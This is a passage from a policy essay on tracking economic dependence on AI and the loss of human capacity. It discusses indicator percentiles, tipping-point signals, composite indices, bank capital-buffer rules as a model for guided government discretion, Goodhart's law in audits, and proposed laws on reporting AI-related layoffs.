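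| Mild | Real interest rates; information-processing equipment as a share of equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Output growth; total factor productivity growth; labour productivity growth; both network-adjusted capital shares; primary energy use |
| Contradictory | None |

The lab's overall verdict was that it saw no decisive evidence of transformation.

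### Is six out of 12 a lot?

If nothing had changed since 2010, each indicator would have a 20% chance of landing at or above the 80th percentile, so an average of 2.4 of the 12 would do so by chance. Six did. If the indicators were independent, there would be only about a 2% chance of six or more landing that high, and about a 7% chance of none falling in the contradictory range.

But the indicators are far from independent. Three of them measure computers, software and research as parts of the capital stock, and output growth and labour productivity growth usually rise and fall together. In an extreme case, the 12 indicators would form four groups of three that always moved together. Six high indicators would then mean that two groups were high, and two or more groups would be high by chance 18% of the time. The true figure probably lies between 2% and 18%. The lab could estimate it by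 simulating all 12 indicators with their past correlations.

The choice of 2010 matters even more. Suppose an indicator has risen by 0.2 points a year since 1997, with independent noise of 0.5 points. The 95th percentile is then about 0.8 points above the 2010 level, and the indicator passes it around 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. It will continue to count as strong evidence as long as it keeps its gains, even if it stops rising. Both indicators in the strong group are of this type, and the lab describes them as continuing their historical upward trends.

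The lab chose this approach so that a persistent trend counts as evidence and an indicator that had been falling must recover properly before it counts. This is reasonable if the transformation began with computers decades ago and AI is its latest stage. But it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether generative AI has changed anything, because an old trend and a new acceleration get the same grade. A second set of grades, centred on the old trend extended to the present, would separate the two. Under those grades, the capital share would probably be neutral unless it had started to rise faster than before.

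Percentile grades also depend on cut-offs, which can make a small change look significant. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* graded real interest rates as neutral in June 2026, when it was called the Takeoff Tracker, and as mild in July. Both times, the lab described rates as elevated but not decisively outside their historical range. An indicator near the 80th percentile can change grade after a tiny movement, so the percentile would be more informative than the grade.

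These cut-offs still differ from the tripwires in AI companies' safety policies. They are based on how unusual a reading is compared with the past, not on what level would be harmful, and nobody has to pause or spend anything when an indicator crosses one.

The method is more useful for tracking dependence than most of the 12 indicators, which concern growth, because an economy could become heavily dependent on AI while growing at 2% a year. A statistical office could use the method to grade the share of decisions that nobody reviews, or the results of unaided drills, but it would first need a history, and those series have barely begun. The lab had more than 20 years of data from before the present wave of AI, and it is too late to collect such a baseline for most measures of capacity.

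### Can a series give warning before it tips?

Ecologists have looked for signs that a system is about to change abruptly, as when fertiliser runoff turns a clear lake murky. A healthy lake recovers quickly from a disturbance, but it recovers more slowly as it nears the tipping point. Researchers call this slower recovery *critical slowing down*. Because the effects of one disturbance then last into the next, the autocorrelation and variance of measurements taken over time should rise before the abrupt change.

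If a fraction φ of each year's deviation carries over to the next year and a new shock of variance σ² is added, the variance of the series is σ²/(1 − φ²). Raising φ from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the variance from 1.3 to 5.3 times that of the shocks, and increases the time a disturbance takes to shrink by half from one year to between six and seven years.

These signals are attractive for monitoring dependence because analysts can use them without knowing where the tipping point is, which Kulveit and colleagues say they don't know. But economic series are too short for them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in φ from 0.5 to 0.7, an analyst would need about 250 readings before the rise and 250 after it, or more than 60 years of quarterly data for each period.

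The signals can also appear for unrelated reasons. The pandemic made most economic series more variable without making them slower to recover. A statistical office that fills gaps in its data by drawing a smooth line between known points will raise the autocorrelation, even if the economy has not changed. Some changes also happen without any slowing beforehand. The American order that cut off access to Claude Fable 5 was a decision by officials, and no one could have predicted it from statistics on developers' output.

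With automated systems, a fall in variance may be more worrying than a rise. When clerks run a firm's payroll, errors and late payments vary from month to month with holidays and staff changes. After the firm hands the work to an AI system, the record may become almost perfectly regular while nobody remains able to step in. An analyst who expects trouble to increase variance would be reassured by this record.

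Measuring recovery directly avoids many of these problems. Each time a system fails, or a firm switches it off for a drill, someone can record how long normal service took to return. If comparable failures took two hours to fix one year, five hours the next and a full day the year after, recovery has clearly slowed, and there is no need to estimate autocorrelation to see it. The main difficulty is that failures differ in size and timing, so planned drills of the same kind are preferable.

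### Baselines that drift

All of these methods compare the present with an earlier state, and people tend to replace that baseline with a more recent one without noticing. Fisheries scientists call this *shifting baseline syndrome*. Each generation of researchers treated the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal and measured losses from there, so they overlooked earlier declines.

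The same could happen with human capacity. Suppose the number of people in a region who can run a payroll by hand falls by 2% a year, and three managers in succession each oversee the work for 20 years. Each sees the number fall by a third. The third manager may never have met anyone who thought the original number was normal, and only someone who compares the last year with the first would know that the number fell by 70% over the 60 years.

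A statistical baseline can also hide slow change if it moves with the data. Many analysts compare each reading with the average of the previous ten years to keep the baseline up to date. In the pay-award example, that average is centred five and a half years back, so with a drift of 0.3 points a year the latest reading is typically 1.65 points below it, and the gap stays that size for as long as the drift continues at that rate. After 30 years the human share has fallen by 9 points, but the latest reading still looks like an ordinary low year.

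A fixed baseline avoids this but makes the choice of starting date more important. The American labour share, for example, has fallen more than three times as far since its 1960 peak as since 2010. Starting from a peak exaggerates a decline, because any peak is partly due to chance, and starting after a decline hides it. An average over several early years is safer than any single reading. An office can also publish the change since two or three different starting periods, so that readers can see how much the result depends on the choice.

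A baseline should sometimes change. If a society decides that it no longer needs people who can do a task by hand, measuring the loss of that skill for another 50 years has little point. The office should then record who made the decision and why, and keep publishing the old series beside the new one for a while. It should also keep the original test materials. A payroll drill from 2026 can serve as a baseline in 2046 only if somebody has kept the time sheets, pay rules and marking scheme, so that clerks can attempt the same 40 payslips.

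## Should the indicators be combined into one index?

A statistical office that tracked everything discussed so far would publish dozens of series on AI use, switching costs, drills, appeals and other topics. A minister with little time would probably prefer one number. A *composite index* provides one by putting several indicators on a common scale, weighting them and combining them.

The main argument for a single index is that people will read it. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, says that the public often finds one index easier to interpret than many separate trends, and that an index helps to compare countries and follow them over time. But an index can hide a serious failing in one area, and its weights are open to political dispute. The alternative is a *dashboard*, which shows the indicators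 side by side without combining them.

*Who Can Change Course?* (2026) uses a dashboard rather than a single index. It draws on the OECD.AI Index, a composite of countries' AI capabilities and policies that the OECD (2026) published in February. It compares a country's score on each of five components, such as research or skills, with the median of 38 countries for that component, and does not use the total score. A weak score on skills therefore stays visible even when the research score is high.

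Readers of a dashboard still combine the indicators, but they do it in their heads with unstated weights, whereas the weights in an index are at least explicit. A government can point to the one series that looks good, and two newspapers can read the same dashboard in opposite ways without admitting that they weigh the indicators differently.

### From a concept to a score

The handbook's first step is to define the concept, which is hard to do for dependence. Many indices mix causes with results, for example by counting both research spending and new products as "innovation". An index of dependence that counts AI use also mixes causes with results.

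The OECD advises choosing indicators based on what is worth measuring, not on what data are available. An office that started from the available data might find eight series on AI use, one on switching suppliers and one on human capacity. If it weighted all ten equally, AI use would make up 80% of the index without anyone having decided that it should.

The third difficulty is missing data. Hardly any country has results from unaided drills, so the office would have to fill the gaps, perhaps with the average of similar countries. This works if the gaps are unrelated to the missing values. But a country may have no drill results because nobody is left who could take part, and no statistical test can rule this out. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) checked how much such estimates affected the ranking of 135 countries in their *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*. Most countries hardly moved,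 but Antigua and Barbuda and the State of Palestine shifted by ten places or more.

The office then has to put the indicators on one scale. A common method gives the worst country 0, the best 100, and the others a proportional score in between. Suppose people could take over 80%, 60% and 40% of AI's work in three countries, which therefore score 100, 50 and 0. Ten years later, the figures have halved to 40%, 30% and 20%. If the office rescales every year, the scores are still 100, 50 and 0, so the index doesn't show the decline. To track dependence, the office must keep the end points fixed, for instance at 0% and 100% of the work.

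### Two countries with the same score

Two hypothetical countries illustrate weighting and aggregation. In country A, AI does 60% of the work in essential services. Within a week, other suppliers' systems could take over 50% of that work, and people could take over 60% of it. In country B, AI does 50% of the work in essential services. Within a week, other suppliers' systems could take over 95% of that work, but people could take over only 5%.

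The index is meant to measure resilience, so a higher score should mean more resilience. This requires reversing the usage figure, which gives A a score of 40 and B a score of 50.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI (reversed) | 40 | 50 |
| Ease of replacing it | 50 | 95 |
| Retained human capacity | 60 | 5 |
| **Arithmetic mean, equal weights** | 50 | 50 |
| **Arithmetic mean, half the weight on ease of replacing** | 50 | 61 |
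| **Arithmetic mean, half the weight on capacity** | 53 | 39 |
| **Geometric mean, equal weights** | 49 | 29 |

With equal weights, both countries have an arithmetic mean of 50. B has almost nobody left who can do the work, but its many competing suppliers offset this in the mean. The ranking therefore depends on the weights. B leads by 11 points if ease of replacement counts for half of the index, and trails by 14 if capacity counts for half.

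The weights in an arithmetic mean determine how much of a gain in one indicator offsets a loss in another. With equal weights, a one-point gain in ease of replacement offsets a one-point loss in capacity, whether capacity is falling from 90 or from 5. Few people who agree that the two are "equally important" would accept that trade-off.

The geometric mean multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root. For B, the product is 50 × 95 × 5 = 23,750, and the geometric mean is 28.7. Improving a low score raises the mean more than improving a high score by the same amount. Raising B's capacity from 5 to 10 adds 7.5 points, while raising its ease of replacement from 95 to 100 adds only 0.5. As the OECD points out, this gives a country more reason to work on its weakest area. But the geometric mean only limits how far high scores can compensate for low ones. If ease of replacement had about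 two thirds of the weight and the other two indicators shared the rest, B would come first again.

A geometric mean also falls to zero if any score is zero. Adeleke and colleagues had many zeros in their data, so when they tested a geometric mean, they added 50 to each score first and subtracted 50 from the result. The same adjustment here would give A 49.7 and B 42.7, shrinking the gap from 21 points to 7. Adjusting for zeros can therefore bring back much of the compensation that the geometric mean was supposed to prevent.

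### How much do the choices matter?

A sensitivity test recalculates an index with other reasonable choices to see how much the results change. Adeleke and colleagues tested 47 versions of their index. Norway ranked first throughout the published range, but China, officially 42nd, ranged from 40th to 72nd. Even among the versions closest to the original method, about a third of countries moved by more than ten places. Geometric means changed the rankings most, especially with equal weights, and the published ranges exclude those versions.

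Tests of an index's weights can also vary them too little to reveal much. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) drew 10,000 random sets of weights and found that five industries moved by only 0.19 places in the ranking on average, but no weight could change by more than five percentage points. The result should reassure people who already roughly agree about the weights, but it is of little use to someone who thinks one of them should be doubled.

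People disagree about how to weight the dependence indicators because they haven't settled which kind of failure the index is for. Suppose each firm's current system fails but its competitors' systems keep running. The work lost is whatever neither another supplier nor people can take over. If whether another supplier can take over a task is unrelated to whether people can, the loss is 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40, or 12% of all essential work, in A and 0.50 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 2.4%, in B. If every system fails at once, other suppliers can't take over any of the work, and the loss is 24% in A and 47.5% in B.

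So B is much safer in the first case and much worse off in the second, and no set of weights can express both facts in one score. Publishing the two estimated losses alongside the three indicators would be better. The estimates are still summaries, but a minister can understand their units, and an actual failure can prove them wrong. An index score of 50 can't be tested this way because it doesn't predict anything.

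### Letting the data choose the weights

Some statisticians avoid arguments about weights by calculating the weights from the data. *Principal components analysis* puts the indicators on a common scale and finds the weighted sum that varies most. It gives large weights to indicators that rise and fall together and a small weight to one that moves independently of the others.

Suppose an index combines three quarterly series: firms' spending on AI, firms' hiring, and the results of unaided drills. Spending and hiring have a correlation of 0.8, because firms cut both in a recession and raise both in a boom, while each has a correlation of only 0.1 with the drills. The first principal component then gives 89% of the weight to spending and hiring together and 11% to the drills. This index would track the business cycle reasonably well, but it would fall in every recession even if firms relied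 on their systems as much as before. It would also count more hiring as a sign of greater dependence, as it does more AI spending, when more hiring might well indicate less dependence.

According to the OECD, such weights correct for overlap between indicators and don't measure their importance. If the indicators are uncorrelated, the method can't produce weights. That could easily happen here, since AI use, ease of replacement and human capacity may change for different reasons.

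A *dynamic factor model* adds time. It assumes that each indicator *i* reflects a hidden common factor *f* plus noise of its own:

*x*ᵢₜ = λᵢ*f*ₜ + *e*ᵢₜ, where *f*ₜ = φ*f*ₜ₋₁ + *u*ₜ

The *loading* λᵢ is how strongly the indicator responds to the factor, φ is how much of the factor carries over from one period to the next, and *u* is new movement in the factor. The model handles gaps and a mixture of monthly and yearly data well, which would be useful here. But economists often remove long-run trends from their series before fitting such a model, which would also remove the slow change the office is looking for. An analyst can instead give the model two factors, one for the business cycle and one that drifts slowly. The analyst would still have to work out what the slow factor represents, because an ageing population or a long rise in education could produce it as easily as dependence on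 AI.

Factor models are more useful for the narrower task of combining several measures of the same thing. If an office has three surveys that all try to measure AI use, their common factor is probably a better measure than any one survey. The office can estimate the weights from the data because everyone agrees on what the surveys should have in common.

### The AI Power Disparity Index

*The AI Power Disparity Index*, a 2025 conference paper by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, is the proposal closest to an index of human influence. The index would track how AI changes the distribution of power between groups, starting with technology companies, governments, universities and civil society.

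They treat power as a relation between two parties and describe each relation by six components. Suppose that an AI company influences a university:

| Component | In this example |
|---|---|
| Bases | The company's money and computing power |
| Means | Research grants |
| Scope | The university's choice of research topics |
| Degree | How much likelier the grants make it to choose certain topics |
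| Cost to the company | What it spends on the grants |
| Cost to the university | What it would lose by refusing them |

Four groups have 12 such relations, counting each direction separately, so even this simple version needs 72 entries. Kim and colleagues doubt that all the components are comparable, and they reject using a single figure for anyone's total power. Despite its name, the result might look more like a dashboard, with a profile of each group, figures for each pair of groups and a written report.

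The index is at an early stage, as the paper completes only the first of the handbook's ten steps, defining the concept, and contains no scores. It recommends choosing the indicators with the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Anonymity matters more than usual for this subject because a campaigner might hesitate to openly contradict a company that funds much of the field.

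Even a finished version would not measure how far a whole economy depends on AI. If a court split the largest AI company into ten, each new company would have less power, but the payroll firm would still have no clerks. And a few companies could control nearly all advanced AI in a country whose firms hardly used it. Ordinary firms like the payroll firm also don't clearly belong to any of the four groups. The component most worth borrowing is the cost of refusing, because it links dependence on a system to its seller's power. A customer that can't do without a supplier has to accept its prices and terms.

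### What would count as validation?

An index can pass every sensitivity test and still measure the wrong thing, so the handbook suggests comparing it with outcomes it should explain. The handbook's example, an index of technological achievement, correlates positively with GDP per person, as expected. An index of dependence cannot yet be checked this way, because no economy has lost its AI systems for long or lost human influence in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe.

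*The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which scores countries' preparedness for AI systems that might be sentient, is in the same position. It follows the handbook's method and relies on expert judgement for its weights, but careful construction can't make up for the fact that no country has yet faced the situation these scores are about.

Agreement with other indices would be weak support for a combined index, since they often draw on the same data. The indices may also disagree. Levy Yeyati (2025) found that the leading indices of countries' readiness for AI diverge and rest on inconsistent concepts, and readiness is easier to measure than dependence.

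Small failures offer a better test. An office could publish scores for 20 industries in January, wait for the next long outage, and check whether the industries with the worst scores lost the most output and took longest to recover. With 20 industries, the two rankings would need a correlation of about 0.45 or more to be distinguishable from chance. The office would have to publish the scores first, because anyone can find weights that fit an outage after it has happened. Planned drills could provide the same evidence without waiting for an outage.

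The index should also stay the same when dependence hasn't changed, for instance when AI companies cut their prices. Such checks can be run without waiting for a disaster, and an index based on spending would fail them because it would move with prices.

Even scores that predicted losses in a two-day outage might be useless for predicting losses from a failure lasting a year, when firms could no longer just postpone the work. An outage also would not test a claim about influence. To test that, an office would need records of cases in which people tried to reverse an automated decision or take back a task, including how often they succeeded and what they spent or lost by trying.

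## How can governments act on the indicators without a fixed trigger?

Even with a reliable indicator, a government has to decide how to respond. If payroll drills across a region take longer every year, it could pay for training, make firms keep a manual fallback, or wait for more data. It could commit to a response in advance, such as funding training once drills take twice as long as they did in 2026, or it could let officials judge each case. Economists call this the choice between rules and discretion.

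### The case for a fixed threshold

A government can set a threshold before anyone has a strong reason to move it. Firms that would have to employ extra clerks can lobby against the cost today, while the workers who would go unpaid in a failure ten years from now don't yet know they will be affected. Officials who decide case by case will also keep finding reasons to wait, since even a long decline includes some better years.

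Outsiders can also check whether a firm meets a threshold. If the rule requires four qualified clerks and a firm has three, a trade union can show that the firm has broken it. The union would find it much harder to show that officials had misjudged a mixed set of indicators. AI companies' capability tripwires have the same advantages.

Thresholds are especially attractive for protecting human influence. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes decisions, in areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. The minimum would apply to decisive coalitions (groups able to settle a decision) and would vary with what each field needs for legitimacy and reversibility. On a five-seat committee that decides by majority, requiring at least one person in every decisive coalition would allow at most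 two AI seats, while requiring people to outnumber AI systems in every such coalition would allow only one.

A government can set a minimum of this kind without knowing where a tipping point lies. It can require that people decide criminal cases because it thinks people ought to, just as it can require a jury of 12 without proving that 11 would be dangerous.

### The case against

Most of the indicators have no such natural limit. Nobody knows whether a fall in the human share of pay awards to 60% would be harmful, and a government that set a threshold at 60% anyway might treat 61% as safe. Definitions also change, and a new survey question can push a reading across the threshold when nothing has happened in the economy.

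Firms can also plan around thresholds. If a legal duty starts at 50 job cuts in a quarter, a firm can avoid it by cutting 49 jobs in March and 49 more in April. The damage may also come before an indicator crosses its threshold. For example, drill times may hold steady while the last two experts cover for everyone else, then double in the year those experts retire.

These objections are weaker against participation minimums, although an organisation can meet a minimum on paper with people who approve whatever the system recommends.

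### Guided discretion in bank regulation

Since the financial crisis of 2007–08, bank regulators have tried a compromise called *guided discretion*. Officials start from a guide based on risk indicators, then use their judgement and a wider range of evidence to decide (Babić and Fahr, 2019, *Shelter from the storm*).

National authorities use a guide to set the *countercyclical capital buffer*, extra capital that banks must build up when lending has grown too fast, so that they can absorb losses and keep lending in a crisis. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, explains how to calculate the guide in its *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010).

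Officials first divide all credit to households and non-financial firms by GDP. They then estimate the ratio's long-term trend, using only data up to the quarter in question, and subtract it. The difference is the *credit-to-GDP gap*. If the gap is below 2 percentage points, the guide is zero. If it is above 10, the guide is 2.5% of banks' risk-weighted assets (their loans and other assets, with riskier ones counting for more). In between,

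guide = 0.3125 × (gap − 2)

so a gap of 6 points gives a buffer of 1.25%.

Officials may set the buffer higher or lower than the guide and use any other evidence they find relevant, but they have to explain their decision in public. The Basel Committee's current rules, in *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026), recommend reviewing the evidence at least every quarter and commenting publicly at least once a year. Banks get up to 12 months' notice of an increase, while a cut takes effect at once.

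British data show why officials need the power to override the guide. By the first quarter of 2009, during the crisis, the gap had reached 23.8 points, partly because GDP was falling. A mechanical rule would have kept the buffer at its maximum when banks needed to use it.

The same data show how delays add up. The British gap first passed 2 points in the third quarter of 2004, three years before the crisis began. But Babić and Fahr note that the latest gap available to officials is usually two quarters old, and banks then have a year to comply. The buffer in force when the crisis began would therefore have been based on the early 2006 gap of 6.2 points, which gives a buffer of about 1.3%, roughly half the maximum.

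### How well has it worked?

The Basel Committee published figures for the gap in the years leading up to 24 banking crises. The table counts the crises in which the gap averaged more than 2 points in the second year beforehand, early enough for banks to respond.

| Type of crisis | Number | Gap above 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Very severe | 9 | 9 |
| Other domestic | 9 | 8 |
| Caused by international exposures | 6 | 3 |

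This record makes the gap look more reliable than it is, because the committee chose the limits of 2 and 10 points with these crises in mind. The gap also gave false alarms. Australia's gap averaged more than 10 points in every year from 2004 to 2007, enough for the maximum buffer, but the committee's list includes no Australian crisis in those years.

The crises that the gap missed are more relevant to dependence on AI. Germany's gap averaged 11 points below zero, and Japan's 6 points below, in the year before their crises of 2007 and 2008. Data on domestic lending didn't reveal the danger because it came from banks' exposures abroad. A country could likewise have reassuring figures on its own AI industry and still be vulnerable to a foreign supplier's failure.

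The gap is also hard to measure in real time. Edge and Meisenzahl (2011) found that later revisions to the US gap were as large as the gap itself, mainly because estimates of the most recent part of the trend were unreliable. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, a defence of the measure, accepts many of the criticisms but calls it a robust single indicator across many countries and crises. These findings are compatible, since an indicator can be useful on average even if any single reading is unreliable.

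Officials' judgement has had mixed results too. *Rethinking Macroprudential Capital Buffers* (Miettinen and Nier, 2025) reports that some 85 jurisdictions had introduced a framework for the buffer, but only 17 had set it above zero when COVID-19 arrived. Reluctance to act may explain some of this, but the guide also contributed. After a long credit boom, the trend stays high for years, so the gap remains negative even while new risks build up.

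Some officials did better than the guide. In 2018, five euro-area countries announced buffer increases, although only France and Slovakia had gaps above 2 points. Slovakia chose a buffer of 1.5% when the guide implied 0.75%. Ireland raised its buffer from zero to 1% in one step, before the standard indicators showed much risk, because its past financial cycles had been unusually large.

The best evidence for rules comes from Döme and Sigmund's *From Official Guidelines to Practice* (2025), which found that European officials' decisions from 2014 to 2023 followed neither the gap nor the other indicators recommended by Europe's financial risk board. One factor that did predict them was how the banking supervisor was funded, which should have little to do with credit risk. Döme and Sigmund also estimate that applying the guide mechanically before 2007 would have built up about €289 billion of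 extra capital, more than the €240 billion that EU governments later spent supporting financial institutions.

That comparison is less decisive than it looks, partly because the guide's designers already knew about the crisis. The total also combines capital in different countries, and capital in Spanish banks couldn't have covered German losses. Germany's gap was negative in 2005 and 2006, so the guide would have required no buffer there.

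Many regulators have responded by requiring some buffer in normal times, before any indicator gives a warning. The Bank of England was the first, in 2016, and the IMF counted 23 countries with such a policy by December 2025. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) describes it as a buffer for times when risks are neither subdued nor elevated. Lithuania chose 1% because banks' losses in past downturns had averaged about 1% of risk-weighted assets. Miettinen and Nier argue that officials don't have to prove a crisis is coming under this policy, and that it costs little if banks build the buffer gradually from profits.

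I think this is the most useful lesson for dependence on AI. A government could keep a reserve of people who can run essential services by hand, and base its size on past failures and drills, without first proving that capacity is declining. The indicators would then help it decide when to enlarge the reserve.

### Careful but late

The committee that dates American recessions uses more discretion than bank regulators do. It belongs to the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* explains that the committee looks at how deep a decline is, how widely it has spread and how long it has lasted, and that an extreme reading on one can partly make up for a weaker reading on another. The committee has no fixed rule for weighting its data.

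This flexibility lets the committee identify recessions that the popular definition, two consecutive quarters of falling GDP, would miss. The 2001 recession, for example, didn't include two such quarters in a row. The committee hasn't changed any announced date since its creation in 1978.

It does this by waiting until it has no doubt. It announced the last six peaks in activity, which mark the start of recessions, four to 12 months after they occurred, and the last six troughs eight to 21 months after. The recessions of 1990 and 2020 had ended before it announced that they had begun.

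Such delays do little harm in a historical record, but they would hinder a government trying to preserve skills. The NBER committee relies mainly on monthly data. If officials needed as many readings as the committee does to confirm a decline in yearly drill results, they would wait between four and 12 years.

### A procedure for dependence

A workable procedure could combine features of both systems. An independent statistical office would publish its indicators on a fixed date each year, with a list of any changes in method. A named minister would then have three months to reply. If several indicators had worsened, the minister would have to explain in writing what the government planned to do, or why it planned to do nothing, and what evidence would change that decision.

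The office would need to define "worsened" carefully, because with 12 independent indicators that move only by chance, at least three will worsen in 98% of years. If an indicator counts only when it lands in the worst 10% of its usual values, three or more will count in about 11% of years. The government would then have to explain a false alarm about once every nine years, which is a small burden. This is still a preset limit, but crossing it only requires the minister to explain.

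The government's response could then grow with the evidence:

| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| One indicator worsens | Check the data and repeat the measurement |
| Several indicators of different kinds worsen | Publish an explanation; run surprise drills at a random sample of organisations |
| The drills confirm a loss of capacity | Pay for training; enlarge the reserve of staff; require manual fallbacks in critical services |
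| An essential service couldn't resume before serious harm | Stop further automation of that service until its staff pass the drills |

The NBER's three criteria would help officials choose between these responses. A moderate decline across every hospital might matter as much as a severe one in a single city.

Ministers could still put off a decision year after year. To prevent this, the law could make the next response in the table take effect by default after two postponements, unless the minister publicly blocked it. The minister would keep the final say, but further delay would require a public decision. Each measure should also end when drill results improve, or firms will have good reason to resist the first one.

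### When to act before there is proof

Suppose it takes eight years to detect a decline in a skill and six years to rebuild it. A government that waits for proof leaves people exposed to a failure for 14 years. If it acts on weaker evidence and starts training people in year 4, the exposure ends in year 10.

Whether starting early is worthwhile depends on the cost of being wrong. In this example, the skill is already scarce in year 1, and there is a 3% chance each year of losing the automated system for good. The service would then stop for up to six years while people learned to run it by hand, and each year without it would cost $20 million. Starting training four years sooner removes four years in which a failure would stop the service for the full six years. The expected saving is 4 × 3% × 6 × $20 million, or $14.4 million.

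If the decline is a false alarm, the government wastes, say, $2 million on a training centre. Acting early is then worthwhile if the chance that the decline is real exceeds about 12%, because 12% of $14.4 million roughly equals 88% of $2 million. A government could well put the chance that high after four years, long before a trend test became significant.

If rebuilding the skill takes only six months, the saving from starting early shrinks to $1.2 million, and the government would need to be about 63% sure before acting. It should therefore act sooner on skills that take longer to restore.

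The difference depends on the training centre costing the same for both skills. If a six-month course needed only a twelfth of the money, the required certainty would be 12% for both. But slow skills also need experienced teachers. After eight years of waiting, the last people able to teach a six-year course may have retired, and rebuilding would then take longer than six years.

The 14-year figure also overstates the danger if plenty of skilled people remain at the start. The government can allow for this by estimating when there will be too few. If a region has 100 people who can run a service by hand, loses five a year and needs 40, it will run short after 12 years. With a six-year training course, it has to start training replacements after six years, when it still has 70 people. It could wait until it had about 43 if the course took six months.

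The figure of 40 is also a threshold, but it comes from a drill that shows how many people the service needs. Fixed thresholds are easiest to defend when they are based on a measured need like this.

### Goodhart's law

Once indicators have consequences, people will try to influence them. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable when people use it as a target. If the government fines firms that have fewer than four qualified payroll clerks, some firms will send four people on a one-day course and call them qualified.

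The designers of the bank buffer anticipated this problem and defined credit broadly, to include bonds and loans from lenders other than banks, partly so that the rule wouldn't encourage banks to move lending elsewhere. Measures of dependence could similarly count work that a firm sends to contractors, since their staff may also rely on AI.

Audits make cheating less attractive. Suppose a firm saves $10,000 a year by letting a clerk get out of practice, and auditors run surprise drills at 5% of firms each year. A fine of $100,000 would cost the firm an average of only $5,000 a year, so it would still gain by cheating. To remove the gain, the fine would have to be at least $200,000, or auditors would have to visit more firms.

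Rotating the measures also helps. One year the auditors might ask staff to calculate night-shift pay, and the next year to correct an underpayment or set up a new employee. A firm that doesn't know which task is coming has to prepare for all of them, which requires most of the skills the rule was meant to preserve.

But rotation makes years harder to compare. The statistical office should therefore repeat one standard drill every year at a separate, randomly chosen group of firms, keep their names confidential and attach no penalty to the result. Firms would have little reason to distort that series, so it could show whether capacity was really changing.

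### Who has the data, and who can demand them?

No single institution has all the data this procedure needs.

| Institution | What it can provide | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical offices | Regular surveys of firms; national accounts | Little on drills, overrides or the cost of switching |
| Financial supervisors | Reports from banks and insurers | Most AI suppliers are outside their powers |
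| AI companies | Detailed records of how customers use their systems | Can't see whether customers still have staff who could do the work |

Financial supervisors come closest to having both the data and the power to demand more. Yet in the Financial Stability Board's 2025 survey, only a little over a third of the authorities with supervisory powers had formal reporting on AI, and most reporting schemes were voluntary. Just over half of the supervisors that collected such data published aggregate results. Some authorities suggested asking a few simple questions, or adding questions on AI to existing reports. That would be cheaper than a new survey and might bring more replies. One authority got a very high response rate to a voluntary survey and credited the simple questions.

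Outside finance, American legislators have proposed making major companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025) announced the bill, called the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025) noted that it had support from both parties even as the Trump administration championed AI. The bill was still a proposal in June 2026, when three members of the House introduced their own version, according to the Office of Congressman Steven Horsford's *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (2026).

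According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Unveil Bill Requiring AI Layoff Reporting*, the Senate bill would require employers to report every quarter on layoffs, hiring, retraining and jobs left unfilled because of AI. The data on unfilled jobs may be the most useful, since American firms have cut young people's employment in exposed jobs mainly by hiring less. The payroll firm lost all four of its clerks without dismissing anyone, so a count of layoffs would miss the change.

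The larger problem is that employers would have to decide which job losses AI had caused. Horsford himself complained that too many companies use AI "as cover to push workers out", which suggests that some already blame it for cuts they would have made anyway. Others might hide AI's role to avoid bad publicity. The Center for AI Safety's private tracker, described in *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026), has the same weakness because it builds on a count of more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. It also leaves out new jobs and people who found other work. A safer design would require firms to report their use of AI and their staff by occupation and age, and leave researchers to work out the causes.

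GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counted six federal bills on the subject between March 2025 and March 2026, including the Clarity Act. The bills focus on better data and on training, but GovAI doubts whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, or expand training quickly enough if the effects arrive fast. It suggests that a fuller response would include stronger unemployment insurance and labour policies that governments can scale up or down with AI's effects. Bank regulators already tie responses to indicators in this way, but they have decades of data and the legal power to make banks comply.
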